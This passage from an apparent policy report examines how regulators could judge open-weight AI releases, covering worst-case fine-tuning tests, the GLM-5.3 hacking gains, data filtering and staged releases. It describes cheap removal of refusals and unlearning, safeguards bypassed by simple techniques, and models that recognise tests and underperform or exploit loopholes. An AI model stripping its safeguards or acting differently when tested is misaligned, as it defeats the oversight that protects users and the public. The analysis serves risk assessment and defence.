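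Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same dangerous training, so their comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. But they also list reasons they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

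The testers imitated an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This covers most criminals. It leaves out governments and other AI companies, which could do more with the weights but may need them less.

### How the comparison went out of date

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little danger depended on what else was available in August 2025. Open models have improved a great deal since. One measure is ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent a month later.

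A developer that repeated OpenAI's comparison today could therefore publish a much more dangerous model and truthfully report that it did not advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

Before publishing its Inkling models, the American company Thinking Machines ran a worst-case fine-tuning study and had four outside organizations test the models. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says that finding a model does not advance dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient." It also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, for instance because people can customize it. It still based its decision to publish mainly on what Inkling added beyond what open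 models already offered.

Most developers have published nothing comparable. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025 and of several image and video generators. Only OpenAI reported testing what people could do by tampering with the weights. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

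Even published tests are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although people can also change a model's behavior by merging it with another model, compressing it or removing parts. Fine-tuning results also vary with the data, the number of training steps and technical settings such as the learning rate, and trying every combination would cost too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds it unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behavior under realistic tampering.

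### Choosing the attacker before the test

A developer can make almost any model look safe by assuming a weak enough attacker. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts to break into a system, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^k.

That is about 10 percent for an attacker who makes five attempts and 87 percent for one who makes a hundred. A developer that chose the number of attempts after seeing the results could pick one that gave the conclusion it wanted. The right number depends partly on the target. Wallace and colleagues point out that an attacker can search a copy of some software for flaws hundreds of times unnoticed, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would risk discovery.

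Drug trial researchers deal with a similar temptation by writing down their analysis plan before they see the data. Zhang proposes that AI developers do the same with their assumptions about attackers. Each attacker profile would cover six attributes, with four or five levels each: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment, money and time. Money, for example, runs from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

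One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized microbiology researcher who works alone, can use a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and spends one to six months on the plan. This person has little experience with AI but already knows the science, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps trained biologists plan and organize the work, rather than whether it can answer textbook questions.

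Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that few described attackers precisely. The company Magic specified an attacker with three months, $1 million for computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Other policies referred only to "terrorists" or "well-resourced" actors, and some described no attacker at all. Under Zhang's proposal, developers would publish complete attacker profiles, outside auditors would check that the tests matched them, and a public registry would record the profiles before anyone knew the test results.

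This would make tests easier to compare and stop developers from quietly changing their assumptions. But the regulator would still have to choose which attacker to base the release decision on. Strong teams can post their modified versions for weaker ones to use. So when the danger comes from an ability in the model itself, such as hacking, the regulator should look mainly at the strongest team likely to share its work. Weaker attackers matter more when causing harm also requires something they can't download, such as a laboratory.

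### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Two models from the summer of 2026 show how much a well-equipped team can change what a model does without building a new one. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June, with weights under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two share the same base model and that every improvement came from post-training. The gains in hacking were large:

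| Test | What the score means | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Percentage of known software flaws found | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Attack-building tasks completed, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | Attack-building tasks completed, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| ExploitBench | Average progress toward exploiting 41 flaws, in percent | 24.4 | 54.4 |

GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4 includes credit for partial progress, so it is not the percentage of attacks the model completed. Kimi K3 scored about 32, yet *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that when American and British government institutes tested it, it did not run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. ExploitGym counts completed tasks, and GLM-5.3 also did more than three times as well as GLM-5.2 there.

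A regulator that tested GLM-5.2 as published in June would have recorded an ExploitBench score of about 24 and, even with a 20-point safety buffer, would have expected modified versions to score below 45. Two months later, a model built on the same base scored 54.4. Longer tests would not have predicted this jump either. Given three times as long, GLM-5.2 completed 39 ExploitGym tasks instead of 29, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 in the shorter time.

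The result also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's explanations. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that extra hacking practice did little for gpt-oss, because the model had already been trained extensively to carry out tasks. But GLM-5.2, which was designed for long coding jobs, had also been trained this way, and further training still more than doubled its ExploitBench score. The amount and variety of practice may explain the difference. OpenAI used 264 puzzles, while Z.AI used AI agents to build a large collection of simulated workspaces, many of them for long engineering jobs, and other agents to grade the attempts. OpenAI's small gain may therefore reflect its training material more than the limits of gpt-oss.

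According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. But the model card reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of building an attack. If Z.AI underestimated the effect of its own training, a regulator could hardly have predicted it from tests of GLM-5.2. People who modify a model may also make it dangerous without meaning to, since better coding skills can help with hacking.

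The two models are much weaker evidence of what a small group could do. Z.AI had built GLM-5.2, so it had the original training methods, experienced engineers and plenty of computing power. It may also have started from an earlier version of the base model that outsiders do not have, and it has not disclosed the training data for GLM-5.3. Z.AI produced the scores itself, and the card describes the test setup for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so better tools during the test could account for some of the gain. However, Artificial Analysis tested the models independently and found that GLM-5.3 scored 7 points higher on a general index of ability.

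A gang with $10,000 probably could not have repeated this work, but it did not need to, because Z.AI later published GLM-5.3's weights too. Who could make such an improvement matters to a regulator deciding on GLM-5.2. If only Z.AI could, the regulator could approve GLM-5.2 and decide on GLM-5.3 separately. If other companies could make it from the public weights, and some of them were outside the regulator's reach, approving GLM-5.2 would have meant accepting something like GLM-5.3 as well.

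A worst-case test thorough enough to discover what GLM-5.2 could become would have meant building GLM-5.3. Few regulators could afford that, and the testers would then have to protect their own dangerous model from theft.

### New tools around the same weights

People can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment with a model that knew little about biological threats because its developers had filtered the subject out of its training data. The model could still answer questions about these threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Nobody has yet measured how such a model compares, on complicated real tasks, with one that learned the subject in training.

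Software that tracks progress and assigns parts of the work to other models can also help a model organize long jobs. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did better with such software, but they gave gpt-oss only basic tools. Spending more on computing can help as well. Zhang cites a study by Britain's AI Security Institute that found higher success rates on hacking tasks when models could generate more text.

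These additions are a problem if approval is tied to a model's digital fingerprint. A hospital could confirm that its copy was identical to the one the regulator tested, but that copy might be far more capable with tools invented a year later. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer significantly changes a model's training or tools, but this doesn't cover tools that outsiders build.

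### Models that recognize tests

Testing relies on a model behaving the same way during the test as it does afterwards. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. A made-up company or an unusually neat puzzle can reveal that a scenario is a test. A model might then behave more carefully than it would in a real office, or perform below its true ability.

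Loopholes can instead make a model seem more capable than it is, by letting it look up the answers. OpenAI blocked websites containing solutions to its hacking puzzles, and Z.AI removed the software's edit history and restricted internet access for similar reasons.

Worst-case tests can uncover some hidden abilities, because training that rewards success tends to bring out what a model can do, as long as the model sometimes succeeds and the testers can recognize success. Finding out whether an AI agent would do damage that nobody asked for is harder. Rewarding the agent for causing damage would show that it can, but not whether it would have done so on its own.

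### Can a test show that a model is safe?

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. Zhang, who quotes these remarks, also reports that Anthropic admitted the same month that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its Opus 4.6 model could help a state with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that clearly ruling out the next level of danger might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods.

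Testers can prove that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it once. However many times they fail, another method might still work. Drug trials have a similar weakness, but when no patient in a trial suffers a particular harm, the rule of three limits how common that harm is likely to be. A hundred failed attempts to make a model dangerous give no such limit, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. They look for one that works, and whoever finds it can share it with others.

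Tests can still inform decisions even if Krueger is right. Regulators approve drugs without proof that they are completely safe, and a worst-case test can support a narrower claim, for example that a skilled team with $1 million and the methods of 2025 could not make gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3. The claim also does not have to hold forever, because most attackers will have little reason to keep improving an old model once better open ones are available.

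That second argument does not help with a model that would be the most capable open model when released. Attackers would have no better open model to switch to, so the regulator would have to rely on the test's prediction until another developer published a stronger one. The argument would also be a poor reason to approve a series of models, each on the assumption that the next would soon make it irrelevant.

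### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct experiment would be to give independent teams the public weights of GLM-5.2 and budgets of $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, without help from Z.AI. If the teams with $100,000 got close to 54 on ExploitBench, a test of the weights as published would be nearly useless for predicting the hacking ability of modified copies. If even the teams with $1 million could not get above 30, a regulator could learn a lot about most attackers from a worst-case test with that budget, though not about other AI companies.

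Researchers could also repeat the gpt-oss study with the training methods and tools of late 2026. If the model still fell short of o3, OpenAI's estimate would have held up for more than a year. If it did much better than o3, they could vary the tools and the training separately to find out which made the difference.

A regulator would need such results for many models. Each developer could register a predicted maximum before release, along with the kind of attacker it assumed, and independent testers could compare the prediction with the best modified version a year later. If modified versions of 20 models exceeded their predictions by an average of 5 points and at most 15, the regulator would have some basis for choosing a safety buffer. If the excess ranged from zero to 60, no practical buffer would be reliable. Casper and colleagues say that researchers still lack the infrastructure to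 test modified models on a large scale.

Accurate predictions of test scores would not show how well those scores predict real attacks. Investigators could help by recording which model an attacker used, how it had been modified and which steps of the attack it carried out. Without such records, a regulator might correctly predict that a model would score 54 on ExploitBench but not know how many hospitals it would put at risk.

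## Whether safeguards can be made to survive modification

A regulator that approves an open-weight model is in effect approving every copy, so it can count only the safeguards that stay in the copies. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of dangerous biology knowledge, and a safeguard lowers the score to 20. If anyone can undo the safeguard for $100, the regulator should treat the model as if it scores 60. If undoing it costs $5 million and takes a team of specialists, the score is 20 for nearly everyone, and the regulator may be able to approve a release it would otherwise have to refuse.

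In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that a regulator sort AI systems into three tiers, with tighter access for more capable systems. If testers had shown that people could remove a system's safeguards, the system would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move to the next, stricter tier until the developer supplied better evidence.

### Kinds of safeguard

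Most models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after they have acquired the knowledge to answer them. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves that knowledge in place. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the refusals of a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can also weaken refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

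Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. The developer trains the model to perform badly on a subject such as virology while keeping its other abilities. In practice this mostly hides the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to remove a safeguard and adjusts the model's weights so that the attempts fail. This has worked in its inventors' tests but less well in tests by others.

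The remaining approach, known as filtering, is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A user then cannot revive the knowledge and has to teach it to the model. Like the changes to the polio vaccine nOPV2, filtering builds the limit into the product instead of relying on the people who handle it.

Casper and colleagues note that enough further training on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing it burdensome.

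### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of filtering. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on all the data, and for the others they removed documents on subjects such as bioterrorism and enhanced pathogens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained several terms from a list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which put back the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

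The researchers tested the models on questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered ones did no better than guessing. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore any of the knowledge, but it quickly undid the unlearning method the researchers used for comparison. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

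The filtered models still did well when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer along with the question. Unlearning blocked this, so the two safeguards complement each other, but no combination of them withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves. This is a good answer for single facts, but a weaker one for a long project in which the model helps to combine many documents.

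They also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping it would interfere with learning the truth. It had no clear benefit over filtering, and sometimes the models' scores on the dangerous subjects went up.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the models' training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. An undated forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at about $200.

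O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount of training is not large, but they expect getting the material to be harder. The public benchmark they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might require rarer expertise. If so, the filter would stop someone who has a computer but no access to experts, but would do little against a trained virologist with a library of papers, or against anyone once such a collection was online.

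Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the properties of proteins, and left proteins from viruses out of the training data. Filtering made the largest models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but left them about as good on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80, because anyone can download the missing sequences.

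Larger models did cost more to restore. A model with 3 billion parameters needed roughly three to six times as much computing as one with 650 million. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $8,000, which would deter some amateurs but few organized groups. The forum post calls the relationship between size and cost a strategic crux for safeguards in general, but the largest models in these experiments are far smaller than the leading language models.

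### Stronger filtering in 2026

Several teams have since tried to make filtering harder to undo. Most used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because small models can learn a measurable amount of it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th when whole documents were removed. Undoing the finer filtering took 13 times as much further training as undoing unlearning. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*.

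In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. At regular intervals during the main training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at medical text. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, this raised the further training needed to undo the safeguard from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, a 20-fold increase. The increase was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method seems to work better as models grow.

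About 100,000 tokens is the length of a novel, and even 2.1 million is only about 0.01 percent of the model's training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* needed far more, probably in part because medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with the biology the models were allowed to learn. The tests also differed. Glarou and Jaggi tried medical exam questions too, but their token counts measure only how much training a model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. Still, a regulator could not assume from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering another subject would hold as long.

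A third method puts most of what a model learns about each sensitive subject into a small, removable module. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that a model with a module removed behaved much like one trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A company could publish the weights without the virology module and host the full version for vetted laboratories.

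The modular approach also worked better when labels were imperfect. When the researchers labeled only half of the training data, the filtered model did as well on the excluded subjects as an ordinary model with 85 percent of the training. The modular model did only as well as an ordinary model with 60 percent. But the researchers tried to restore the lost knowledge with only about half a million tokens, which they describe as the budget of a limited adversary.

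Casper and colleagues report, however, that the filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, a large commercial model, was ineffective. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the problem was filtering itself or the way it was done.

### Why claims of durability have failed

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a form of tamper-resistant training and described it as the first method to hold up under the paper's rigorous tests. The tests included 28 attacks, some with up to 5,000 steps of further training.

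Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested this method and a similar one called representation noising. They mostly used types of attack that the inventors had claimed the safeguards could withstand, but small changes in the test setup often made the safeguards much weaker. In one experiment, they ran one of the original attacks on representation noising five times, with only random variation between runs. At some settings, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard.

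The inventors' figures were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so the original results were real. But an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

The choice of questions can mislead too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on their four-option biology test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A model might therefore appear to regain dangerous knowledge when it has only become better at taking tests. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone.

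Researchers have also tended to test one kind of modification, further training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to it is an incomplete measure, because people who run their own copy may get around a safeguard without changing the weights. Another framework, *TamperTest*, tracks a model throughout further training instead of only before and after. It can therefore distinguish a safeguard that fails almost immediately from one that weakens slowly, even if both have failed by the end.

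A sound test also needs a comparison model trained without the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues describe earlier work on Evo 2, a genetic model whose developers had left many viral genomes out of its training data. Further training on such genomes improved some of its risky abilities, but nobody could tell how much of the safeguard this had removed because it was unknown how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

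Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, citing burglary ratings for safes as an example. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify the attacker's budget, time, data and methods, as in the worst-case tests of dangerous abilities. It would also report the attacker's best result over many attempts, because an average would hide the successes that matter.

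### Filtering out the ability to hack

Filtering seems to work best when an ability depends on specific facts found in a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering can suppress knowledge of biological threats but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking skill probably falls between the two. Some of it is specialized, but much of it comes from understanding how programs work. A model that can explain why a program mishandles a long password already has some of the understanding needed to exploit the mistake, and a programmer needs the same understanding to fix it.

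The evidence so far suggests that models are often limited by something other than specialist knowledge. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon reports that the model answered more security questions than its predecessor, but that this did not make it more capable of carrying out attacks. *CyberGym* (2025), a test built on real software flaws, compared flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. The disclosure date had a limited effect on the results, so the models were probably not just remembering published reports. Both tests used models much weaker than today's. More recently, GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than its developer expected, which is evidence that the skill can develop after the filtering stage.

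Separating harmful from harmless material is also harder in cybersecurity. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a method that marks dangerous passages in the training data instead of deleting them. For biology, general text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add more than 4,000 security documents, because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind and the model would otherwise have refused too many legitimate requests. One of the modules that Roland and colleagues tested covered cybersecurity, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could break into computer systems. They warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

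Even successfully removing hacking skill from a model would make it less useful for defense. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need AI that can attack, so that they can find weaknesses before criminals do. The paper also notes that records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain, which would slow down anyone trying to restore the skill. But databases of known flaws are public, and a model practicing on a computer gets quick feedback on whether an attempt worked, whereas someone trying to make a bioweapon has to wait for a laboratory experiment.

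Filtering may still remove some specialized hacking knowledge, and nobody appears to have published a large test that rules out a bigger effect. Until someone does, a regulator should judge an open model's hacking ability as if there were no filter.

### What a regulator could rely on

A regulator should give refusals and unlearning no credit against deliberate misuse. Filtering deserves some credit when it targets narrow biological knowledge, mainly against people who cannot get the missing material. To give it more, the regulator would need evidence from a model close in size to the one awaiting approval, or a reliable trend across several smaller ones.

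Suppose a developer's filtered model scores 20 on a realistic set of biology tasks, and an unfiltered version scores 60. The regulator hires three independent teams and gives each $1 million, six months, the best available collection of the filtered-out material and permission to use any method. The teams may also give the model documents and tools during the tasks. If the best team raises the filtered model's score to 28, the regulator could reasonably treat 28 as the model's score, plus a margin for methods not yet invented. If one team raises it to 55, the regulator should give the safeguard almost no weight, even if the other two teams failed.

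As in other worst-case tests, the budget should match what the strongest group likely to share its work could spend. If 1,000 people download a modified version that cost $1 million to make, the cost averages $1,000 per user, though most of them paid nothing.

Training an unfiltered version of a very large model just for comparison would be expensive, and the developer would have to guard it against theft. The modular method might help, since one training run produces models both with and without the sensitive knowledge. Researchers would first have to show that the method works at full size and that the separation survives post-training, neither of which Roland and colleagues have tested.

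## What staged releases of AI models have achieved

People who have a model's weights can undo most of its safeguards, so a developer has to deal with most dangers before publishing the weights. A staged release gives the developer time to do this, although it still can't recall the weights once they are published. During the earlier stages, the developer can watch how people use the model while it can still cut off their access, and defenders can repair their software before attackers get the same tool.

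### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing news stories, and warned that people might use it to mass-produce fake ones. The company at first published only the smallest of four versions, then released the next two in May and August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside researchers studied whether readers believed the model's text and whether software could detect it. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

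In August, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version of GPT-2, which they had built from OpenAI's public description with about $50,000 worth of computing. For roughly the last two months that OpenAI withheld its model, people could already download this copy. A staged release can limit access only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. GPT-2 also turned out to do little harm, so its release is poor evidence on whether staging prevents harm.

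Meta lost control of LLaMA in 2023 because it gave approved researchers the weights, which soon leaked. Approving each recipient helps little if there are many. If each of 1,000 researchers has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 percent. With ten researchers, it is about 5 percent. Users of a hosted model cannot leak the weights because they never receive them.

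### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.AI avoided Meta's mistake. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it withheld the weights and let subscribers use a hosted version from $18 a month. Axios reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. According to KrASIA, Z.AI at first limited the most sensitive hacking functions to partners and verified users. Z.AI said it needed about two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards.

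Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) that, as far as he knows, Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia later worked with Z.ai on the framework that presents this release as a good example of staging.

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The license requires a security review only of very large hosting companies. This makes some sense because the model's 753 billion parameters are far too many for an ordinary computer, so many people will use it through a host that can filter requests and cut off users. But smaller hosts need no review, and criminals can ignore the license. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news article, mentions a report of attackers running an open-weight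 model on cloud servers they had hijacked.

The delay also did not cover every version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the full GLM-5.3 weights were still to come, but that Z.AI had already published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. Z.AI released Flash under the MIT license, which has no review requirement.

### What Z.AI reported about its tests

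Little is public about what Z.AI did in the two weeks. The tests it described in most detail took place before the announcement. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and from six security groups, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. This is good evidence that the model can find flaws, but it does not show whether the model would refuse to help a criminal find them.

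Z.AI described three layers of safeguards: filters that block abusive requests before they reach the model, a check on a task's purpose while the model works on it, and refusals trained into the model. According to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, the company said at the launch that only the trained refusals would still work after it released the weights publicly. Work on the other two layers during the delay could therefore protect the hosted model but not the public copies.

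Z.AI does not seem to have published how often GLM-5.3 refused malicious requests before or after the two-week delay. The model card for *GLM-5.3* gives scores for coding and hacking but none for safeguards. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the published model any safer.

### What outsiders found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its tests on 29 September, and Japan's AI Safety Institute and the security company Irregular published theirs in late October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's results. Most of the testers used ExploitBench, the test based on 41 Chrome flaws.

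| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Average ExploitBench score | 54% | Mythos 5: 78% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench score, best of three attempts | About 61% | Kimi K3: 32% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench score, one attempt | 52% | Opus 4.8: 33% |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks in 410 ExploitBench attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Irregular | Simulated attacks completed at least once, out of 13 | 3 | Its best result for an open model |

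The open model GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview completed an attack in about 14 percent of attempts and GLM-5.3 in about 12 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. But Anthropic had better models by then. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.AI's own six-hour test, Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, completed 247 attack-building tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

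Anthropic competes with Z.AI and would benefit if customers or governments turned against open Chinese models. Its findings on GLM-5.3's ability are still credible, because the other testers also found a large improvement over earlier open models. Its claim that simple techniques usually bypass the safeguards has less independent support, though Irregular, which tested the version Z.AI officially released, reports that the model did not refuse any of the 13 attack scenarios.

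ExploitBench is a limited guide to real attacks. Japan's institute points out that it runs the JavaScript engine without the other defenses of a full browser, and that the flaws or their fixes may have been in GLM-5.3's training data. Irregular found a similar problem in a separate test, which involved finding flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which could make a planted change easier to spot.

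Memory cannot explain everything, however, because Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser, then confirmed in an isolated environment that the whole attack worked. According to Le Fil IA (2026), a French AI news site, Anthropic also had the smaller Flash version build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Z.AI had published that version with no license conditions on security. The site also reports that copies of GLM-5.3 without safeguards were already circulating online.

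By then a recall was impossible. The model's page on Hugging Face has shown 410,074 downloads in a month and 40 derived models, of which 37 are compressed versions that need less memory. One user can download a model many times, so the number of users is probably much smaller. But a few people with copies would be enough to keep the model in circulation.

### What defenders gained from GLM-5.3

In Anthropic's report, Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities help defenders. The flaws that Z.AI's models found before the announcement included some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.AI also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Maintainers of open-source software could ask for a scan. By mid-September, according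 to Z.AI, 100 security firms had connected GLM models to their products or their own work.

GLM-5.3 is also fairly cheap. In the Japanese test, it used an average of $3.70 worth of computing to reach the first stage of an attack, compared with $7.26 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The lower cost would allow more attempts, both by small companies that check their own software and by criminals.

Most of these benefits did not depend on publishing the weights. Z.AI's partners found the 2,436 flaws while the company still controlled the model, and OpenVuln is a hosted service. Public weights mainly help defenders who must keep their data private or whose requests a provider would block, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Some of the 100 firms may be among them, but Z.AI has not said how many run their own copies.

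### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders a much longer lead with Mythos Preview and never published the weights. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but offered it only for defensive use, through Project Glasswing, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete one. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

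*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the program was meant to let software companies, governments and others find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic says participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Epoch AI collected accounts from several participants. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model did not find entirely new kinds of flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks said such models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare, which protects websites, said Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped the company decide which minor flaws mattered.

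The lead over open models lasted 143 days, from 7 April until Z.AI published GLM-5.3 on 28 August. This is consistent with AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. In Commey's model, with the same assumptions as before, a lead of 143 days gives defenders a 69 percent chance of finishing first, compared with 14 percent for a lead of two weeks. The real chances were probably lower for both leads, since attackers got their substitute in less than five months.

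Software makers also have to write a repair for each of the 10,000 flaws found, and then every hospital and bank that uses the affected software has to install the repair. Attackers can study a repair to learn what was wrong and attack anyone who has not installed it yet. Chmura expected Mythos to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks, and expected more attacks on known but unrepaired flaws. A small hospital outside the program benefited only if its suppliers took part and it kept its software up to date.

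Anthropic also chose who could take part, and companies it left out had no equivalent tool. But Anthropic could withdraw access if someone abused the model, which Z.AI can no longer do with GLM-5.3. Glasswing shows that defenders can make use of several months with a hosted model, but not that publishing the weights afterwards would have been safe.

### What two weeks could show

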